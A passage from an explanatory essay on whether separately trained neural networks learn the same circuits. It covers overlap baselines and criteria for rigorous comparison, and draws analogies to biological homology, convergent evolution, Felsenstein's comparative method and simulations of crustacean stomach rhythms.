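It does not prove that the circuits are the same, either. One pair of searches gives a poor estimate of the noise floor, and two different circuits could happen to share 10 connections. Suppose instead that repeated searches of each network always shared between 9 and 11 connections, for overlaps of 0.29 to 0.38, while searches of different networks shared only 4, for an overlap of 0.11. That difference would be worth investigating, but it could still come from mistakes in matching the components, which lower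 the overlap between networks but do not affect the noise floor.

Researchers also need to know how much overlap to expect by chance. If two circuits each contain a random share p of a network's connections, their overlap will be about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

In the copying experiment, circuits in the smallest Pythia model contained about 31% of the connections, so chance would give an overlap of about 0.18. Circuits in the largest model contained about 2.8%, so chance would give about 0.014. The measured overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model, about four times the chance level, and 0.385 in the largest, about 27 times. Part of the smallest model's higher score comes from keeping so many connections, so the raw scores alone are not a fair comparison of how successful the search was in the two models.

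The baseline for two separate networks also has to include the step that matches their components, because choosing the best matches raises the overlap by itself.

### What would a rigorous comparison need?

Researchers should first decide what would count as the same circuit. A second 2026 paper titled *Position*, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, recommends stating the quantity a study aims to measure, the interventions it allows, and which explanations its evidence cannot tell apart. They compare the problem to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Two circuits may likewise seem the same until someone tries the right intervention.

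To compare circuits across networks, researchers also need to repeat the circuit search within each network to measure how much the method's results vary. They need to train networks from several seeds as well, to see how much networks differ under the same training recipe. If the method uses sparse autoencoders, researchers would also have to retrain those, because the dictionaries they learn can differ greatly even for the same model.

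If two networks share a circuit, the effect of changing a part of the circuit in one should predict the effect of changing the corresponding part in the other. Ablating a circuit in each network separately would show that both circuits matter, but not that they work the same way.

Finally, some possible result should count against similarity, and there should be evidence that the method can produce it. Several published designs meet some of these requirements.

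| Requirement | A design that meets it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion fixed in advance | McCann required a correlation of 0.99 when predicting the effects of ablations from one network to another | Very small networks trained to track brackets |
| Repeated discovery within each network | Bayat Makou and colleagues ran three searches per condition | Compared kinds of input, not networks |
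| Several seeds | Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks to combine permutations | Small networks and an artificial task |
| A chance baseline | Wang and colleagues compared their matches between Pythia and Mamba with matches to a random dictionary | Tested features, not circuits |
| Interventions that transfer | Jiralerspong and Bricken used a direction from Llama to make Qwen sycophantic | Tested one direction, not the circuit that uses it |
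| A result that would count against similarity | Sun and Toneva's method distinguished sorting programs from counting programs | They had written the programs themselves |

McCann's test used a fixed criterion and interventions that should have transferred, and the networks failed it. The two-rule experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues used criteria set in advance, models from six seeds, repeated searches and a chance baseline for circuits of the same size. But it compared two circuits within each model, not the same circuit in different models. None of these designs meets all six requirements for circuits in separately trained language models. One obstacle is computing time. Finding the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours in models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

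## What does the comparison of species teach?

Biologists have compared the parts of different species for centuries and have run into many of the same problems. They distinguish homology, in which two species inherited similar parts from a common ancestor, from convergent evolution, in which the similarity arose independently, usually because the two lineages faced a similar problem.

The forelimbs of bats and whales are homologous. One supports a wing and the other a flipper, but the bones inside are very similar because both animals inherited them from a common ancestor, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *Hands Or Wings, Flippers Or Paws?*. The eyes of squid and vertebrates are a standard example of convergence. Both are camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina, but the last common ancestor of the two groups had no eye that could form an image, according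 to *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*.

A species can keep a trait simply because its ancestors had it. But if the same trait arises several times independently, something about the problem it solves, or about the materials available for solving it, probably favours that trait. Universality in networks is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same circuits because something about the problem or the materials favours those circuits.

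### The same at what level?

Whether birds and bats have the same forelimbs depends on whether we compare them as limbs or as wings, so a claim of sameness needs a stated level. Memorial University's *Analogy of forelimbs* classes the forelimbs as homologous as limbs, because both keep the sequence of arm bones and digits found in flightless ancestors. As wings they are only analogous, because flight evolved separately in the two groups. A bird's whole forearm supports its wing, while much of a bat's wing stretches between its second and fifth fingers.

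Species can also converge at one level and not at another. The eyes of squid and vertebrates have very similar optics but different wiring. In a squid's eye, light reaches the light-sensitive cells directly. In a vertebrate's eye, it first passes through several layers of other cells, and some cells in the retina process the signal before it goes to the brain.

Brigandt's *Homology* describes cases of homology at one level without homology at another. The gut is homologous in all vertebrates, but it forms from the roof of the embryonic gut cavity in sharks, from the floor in lampreys and from both in amphibians. Conversely, the gene pax-6 is important for the development of both insect and vertebrate eyes, although these eyes did not come from a common ancestral eye. Biologists therefore no longer expect homology at one level to establish whether there is homology at another.

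A neuron found in two species may belong to a different circuit in each. Many sea slugs have a neuron called C2. In some species it helps the animal swim by bending its body up and down, but other species with C2 cannot swim this way. *Neurochemical and Neuroanatomical Identification of Central Pattern Generator Neuron Homologues* concludes that this kind of swimming probably evolved several times, each time from neurons that already had another function. Corresponding attention heads in two language models could likewise belong to different circuits.

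### How do biologists decide?

In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane set out three criteria for recognising homologous parts, all of which biologists had used before. Zachos and Hossfeld, in *Adolf Remane (1898-1976) and his views on systematics, homology*, give these examples:

1. Position: the parts have the same place in comparable structures. The thigh bone is the first part of the hind limb in both humans and dogs.
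2. Detailed structure: parts can be homologous if they agree in specific features, and complicated features count for more than simple ones. Sea squirts and vertebrates, for example, both have a notochord, a stiff rod along the back.
3. Intermediate forms: parts that differ in both position and structure can be homologous if a series of intermediates connects them. Two tiny bones in the mammalian ear correspond to the jaw joint of other vertebrates, and both embryos and the evolutionary record show the transition.

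The third criterion has a weakness, which *Fundamentals of Plant Morphology and Plant Evo-Devo (Evolutionary Developmental Morphology)* illustrates with four forms that have the traits abc, bcd, cde and def. Each form shares two traits with the next, but the first and last share none.

Biologists also compared embryos, reasoning that homologous parts develop from the same precursor. The results sometimes contradicted comparisons of adults. In the nineteenth century, biologists who studied adult fish tended to think that paired fins came from gill arches, while those who studied embryos tended to think they came from folds along the sides of the body. Brigandt reports that the two groups never resolved the conflict, and that many young researchers turned to experimental work instead.

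Today biologists test homology against a family tree. *Embracing the comparative approach* describes how researchers first propose that two parts are homologous because they are similar, then check whether the proposal fits what they know about how the species are related. For example, bats are the only mammals with wings, and crocodiles, the closest living relatives of birds, have none. Two separate origins of flight explain this better than a single winged ancestor whose other descendants all lost their wings. Researchers have to build the tree from traits other than the one they are testing, because otherwise the argument is circular.

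However, biology cannot supply a ready-made definition of sameness. Ramsey and Peterson (2012) write in *Sameness in Biology* that there is no consensus on how to understand homology, despite its central importance.

Most of the criteria have a rough equivalent in neural networks, and several overlap with Trott's axes.

| Criterion | Nearest equivalent in networks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
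| Position | Which components a part receives information from and passes it to | Numbering is arbitrary, and depth can differ between networks |
| Detailed structure | A complicated pattern of weights or responses | Different weights can compute the same function |
| Intermediate forms | Checkpoints from one training run | No checkpoints lead from one separate run to another |
| Development | When a part forms in training, and from what | Many circuits form at about the same time |
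| Family tree | Records of which models developers built from which | Networks with separate starting weights have no tree |

When comparing the positions of parts, biologists have long relied more on connections than on absolute location. The French anatomist Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire identified parts by what they were attached to, since the same nerves supply the same muscles in different species. This approach carries over fairly well to neural networks, because renumbering the attention heads in a layer does not change which later components use their outputs.

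Remane's preference for complicated features also applies to neural networks. A neuron that responds to commas is so simple that finding one in each of two language models is little evidence that the rest of their circuits match. The high-low frequency detectors in image networks are better evidence, because the pattern of weights leading into them is more complicated.

Researchers can also build intermediate networks, as Zhong and colleagues did between their Clock and Pizza networks. As with the four plant forms, a continuous series between two networks does not show that they work the same way.

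### Related species are not independent cases

A zoologist might measure eight species to find out whether larger animals have larger brains. *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (Felsenstein, 1985) explained why treating those species as eight data points can give a badly wrong answer.

Suppose the eight species are four pairs of close relatives. The members of each pair have had little time to diverge, so measuring the second adds little information. A standard test assumes 8 − 2 = 6 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the amount of independent information left after fitting a line. The data contain only about 4 − 2 = 2, so the test will give significant results too often.

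Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. Two traits are unrelated within each group, but one group happens to have higher values of both. A standard test shows a significant correlation, although the effective number of independent data points is closer to 3 than 40. Picking species at random does not help, because they still come from the same two groups.

His solution is to analyse differences between relatives. If two species have the values X₁ and X₂ for some trait, he calculates

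(X₁ − X₂) / √(v₁ + v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ represent how much change to expect in each species since they split. The difference depends only on what happened after the split, so it is independent of the differences within other pairs. Felsenstein then does the same for the second trait and tests whether the two sets of differences go together. By also comparing estimated ancestors, he gets seven independent differences from eight species.

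The calculation requires a reliable family tree and assumes that traits change like a random walk. Some reviewers found the message "rather nihilistic" and asked for a method that did not need an accurate tree. Felsenstein had none, but he suggested comparing pairs of species, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, where each pair is clearly separate from the others. This would discard at least half of the data.

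### How many cases are ten models?

The same reasoning applies to AI models, which can be related in several ways. When developers adapt one base model for different purposes, every version starts with the same trained weights. A circuit that appears in all of them may have formed only once, so this is close to literal inheritance. Other models have separate starting weights but share their training text or architecture, and the Pythia models share both. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs, and the imitating model may learn quirks that it would not have learned from ordinary text.

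Suppose we want to know how much language models in general rely on a certain circuit, and we measure this in n models from one family. If what they share gives any two results a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average from

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent models. For ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models from the family barely helps, since the number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. The value 0.5 is only an illustration. To estimate the real correlation, researchers would have to measure the same circuit in several models from each of many families.

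Which models count as independent depends on the claim. The 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on permutations differ in their seeds, so they are 50 independent cases of what that training recipe produces, but much closer to a single case for a claim about other recipes. Likewise, a shared training text is a problem for showing that the structure of language itself leads to a certain circuit, but not for finding out what models learn from that text.

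A large sample of models can be less informative than it looks if many of them are related. *Alignment between Brains and AI* compares 630 language and vision models with human brain scans and treats the similarities between them as a form of convergent evolution. Better language models matched the brain more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. The study made over 60 million measurements, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many separate families the 630 models represent. If most of the models came from a few families, differences between those families could account for much of the correlation.

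Felsenstein allowed researchers to ignore the family tree in only one case, when a trait responds almost immediately to the current environment. Networks with separate random starting weights meet this condition because they inherit no trained weights. But Felsenstein added that two traits could still be correlated because both respond to the same environmental factor. Shared training text is such a factor, so separate starting weights don't make models fully independent.

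Comparing separate pairs could work for models too. To test whether larger models rely more on induction heads, researchers could take one small and one large model from each of six families and record only which relies on them more. If size made no difference, the chance that the larger model would rely on them more in all six families would be 1 in 64. The test still assumes that the families changed independently. Felsenstein warned that species in separate lineages can change together because they face the same weather or predators. Model families can likewise change together because AI developers adopt one another's methods.

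When developers do not say how they trained a model, researchers may not know which other models it is related to, and might try to infer this from the models' internals. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combined several similarity measures for vision models, and the combined measure separated known families of models more sharply. But it would be circular to infer that models are related because their representations are similar, and then use that relationship to judge whether the similarity is surprising.

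Closely related species can also have different circuits. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes two species of deer mouse. A midbrain circuit controls escape from threats in the species that lives among dense vegetation, but the same region does not control escape in the species that lives on open dunes and tends to freeze when threatened.

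The article also warns against relying on one well-studied species. Researchers who worked only on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* thought a certain receptor belonged to a circuit dedicated to avoiding high temperatures. But in other fruit fly species, the circuit's structure and the temperatures it responds to vary with the species' preferred climate. GPT-2 small has had a similar role in circuits research, and results from it could also be unrepresentative. Neuroscientists still debate how many species are enough to establish a general principle.

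### One rhythm from many circuits

So far the question has been whether similar parts have a common origin. A simulation by Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) bears on a different question, whether similar behaviour implies similar mechanisms. It modelled the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of neurons produces to move part of a crustacean's stomach.

The simplified version of the circuit has three neurons. A pacemaker called AB/PD fires a burst of signals and inhibits the other two, LP and PY. When the burst ends, LP recovers and fires first, then PY fires, and the cycle repeats. Seven synapses, all inhibitory, connect the neurons.

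Prinz and colleagues varied both the synapses and the neurons. Each of the four synapses onto AB/PD and LP could have five strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron almost completely in check. The three synapses onto PY could have six. There were also five versions of AB/PD, five of LP and six of PY, with different electrical properties. This gave

5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000 circuits.

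They simulated every circuit, and about 20% produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, they recorded the rhythm in 99 lobsters and measured 15 features, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. A simulated circuit passed only if all 15 features were within two standard deviations of the lobster average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

The circuits that passed varied widely. All 150 combinations of neurons could produce the rhythm, and the strengths of six of the seven synapses ranged from zero to the maximum. In one pair of circuits with almost the same output, every property that the researchers plotted differed by at least a factor of three.

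The normal range for lobsters is wide, so some of this variety could have come from differences in the rhythm. To check, Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit, and found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively, that came within 10% of each on all 15 features. Even within these groups, most synapses varied over the whole range.

Conversely, circuits with identical synapses but different neurons could produce completely different rhythms, so even a wiring diagram that included every connection strength would not have been enough to predict a circuit's rhythm.

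Almost 98% of the circuits failed, so the results do not mean that any circuit works. The strength of the synapse from LP to PY was also tightly restricted. It was above 3 nanosiemens in half of all the circuits tested, but in only 0.1% of those that passed. The corresponding synapse in real animals is weak, as the simulation would predict. The speed of the rhythm also depended largely on which pacemaker the circuit had. The result resembles weak universality, in which a large family of solutions has a few properties in common.

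Again, how different the circuits are depends on the level of description. They all share one wiring diagram, except where a synapse was set to zero, and the researchers chose neurons that already behaved like those in real animals. The simulation shows that very different settings can produce the same rhythm, but not that circuits with different overall plans could.

A search through all possible settings also doesn't reveal which ones real animals use. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations is adequate for deciding how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues do cite some experimental support, from measurements in which the same neuron's electrical properties varied severalfold between animals. For artificial networks, the corresponding question is which solutions training reaches. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic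 plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* comes a little closer to this, because it used simulated evolution to find circuits for the same rhythm. Across those circuits, seven of the 15 settings still covered more than 94% of the allowed range, although the sample was small.

Stricter tests might reduce the variety of circuits. Real pyloric circuits also have to work when chemicals in the body alter their neurons and synapses. Prinz and colleagues suggest that adding this requirement could rule out many of the simulated circuits, as the contravariance principle would predict. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that circuits that seem identical can respond differently to a disturbance, such as an injected current that shifts the timing of their bursts. Ablations and other interventions can expose hidden differences between artificial networks for the same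 reason.

### Uses of the analogy

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, uses biology mainly as a source of ideas. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), which is self-described rough notes, Olah likens researchers who look inside a network to the anatomists who performed the first dissections. Comparing several networks is then like comparative anatomy, and following one through training is like studying how an embryo develops.

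Olah compares universality to convergent evolution but sees an important mismatch. Familiar examples of convergence, such as echolocation in dolphins and bats, are abilities, and it is no surprise that networks acquire the same abilities. Two networks with the same feature are more like two species that evolved the same internal chemical. A shared circuit is more specific still, and Olah compares it to the same mutation arising more than once. The many convergent abilities in nature are therefore weak evidence that different networks will learn the same circuits.

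The notes also describe a pattern for which Olah could not find a good biological counterpart. Some of the largest image networks have several specialised versions of the high-low frequency detector in place of the general one. *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates* discusses a concept that may fit. A brain region can be homologous as a whole in birds and mammals even if it develops into a different number of cell clusters in each. Researchers could compare a general detector in one network with a group of specialised detectors, taken as a whole, in another. Biologists justify their comparison by showing that both regions develop from the same part of the embryo. Networks have no embryo, so researchers would need other evidence that the specialised detectors belong together, such as shared inputs.

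Jan, in *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions*, argues that universality in biology means shared principles, with details that depend on anatomy, ancestry and environment. This is close to weak universality. For example, neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle occur in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques, but they form pinwheel patterns in only some animals. Felsenstein's warning applies here, because pigeons, turtles and macaques are vertebrates and may have inherited these neurons from one ancestor.

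Kist (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, wants to use the biological terms to classify network designs. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two sizes of one image network, would be homologues. A transformer and a network built from sliding filters would be analogues if both classify images well. Kist proposes an overall score,

S = αS₁ + βS₂ + γS₃,

where S₁ measures the similarity of the designs, S₂ the similarity of outputs or internal representations, and S₃ how the two interact. The weights α, β and γ are still to be chosen. Kist hopes that such scores could produce a family tree of architectures and identify designs that break after small changes.

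The proposal is about designs more than learned circuits. Kist points out that one small network can compute AND, OR or XOR depending on its weights, so identical designs can perform different computations. A single total would also hide the level at which two networks are alike, and the example of bird and bat wings shows why that level matters. Kist calls the biological comparisons "conceptual rather than literal". Both peer reviewers approved the article with reservations.

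Frank (2025), in *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, uses artificial networks to suggest hypotheses about circuits in cells. Frank writes that "mostly, we do not know" how similar the two kinds of circuit are. One example is a network of 20 nodes with random connections that never change. Learning adjusts only how the nodes' values are combined into a prediction, yet the system could forecast a varying signal well using just seven of the nodes. Frank concludes that the connections between individual nodes may have almost no relation to what the whole circuit does. If so, two such circuits that did the same job would still look unrelated when compared connection by connection.

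### Where the analogy fails

Networks with separate random starting weights have no common ancestor, so strictly speaking none of their circuits can be homologous, however similar they are. Designers do copy and modify earlier architectures, but trained circuits are not passed on with the design. Biologists use Remane's criteria to help tell inheritance from convergence. Researchers already know that similarities between separately trained networks are convergent, so for these networks the criteria can only help show how detailed the convergence is.

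Remane thought that a trait was less likely to be homologous if it also occurred in clearly unrelated species. By contrast, finding a feature in very different neural networks supports the claim that it is universal. Similarities between models adapted from the same base are weaker support, because the models may have inherited them.

Biologists also cannot rerun the evolution of vertebrates to see whether the same eye appears. Researchers can retrain a small network from hundreds of random seeds, or change its training text while keeping everything else fixed. They can therefore create independent cases, whereas biologists have to correct for shared ancestry among species. Retraining the largest models costs so much that researchers mostly lose this advantage.

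Finally, researchers can read and change every weight in an artificial network, and test thousands of interventions on identical copies. Neuroscientists can rarely measure every connection in a living circuit, let alone reset them all. Comparisons between networks can therefore meet a higher standard of evidence than comparisons between brains. But complete access does not make the circuit obvious, as Méloux and colleagues found with their tiny XOR network.
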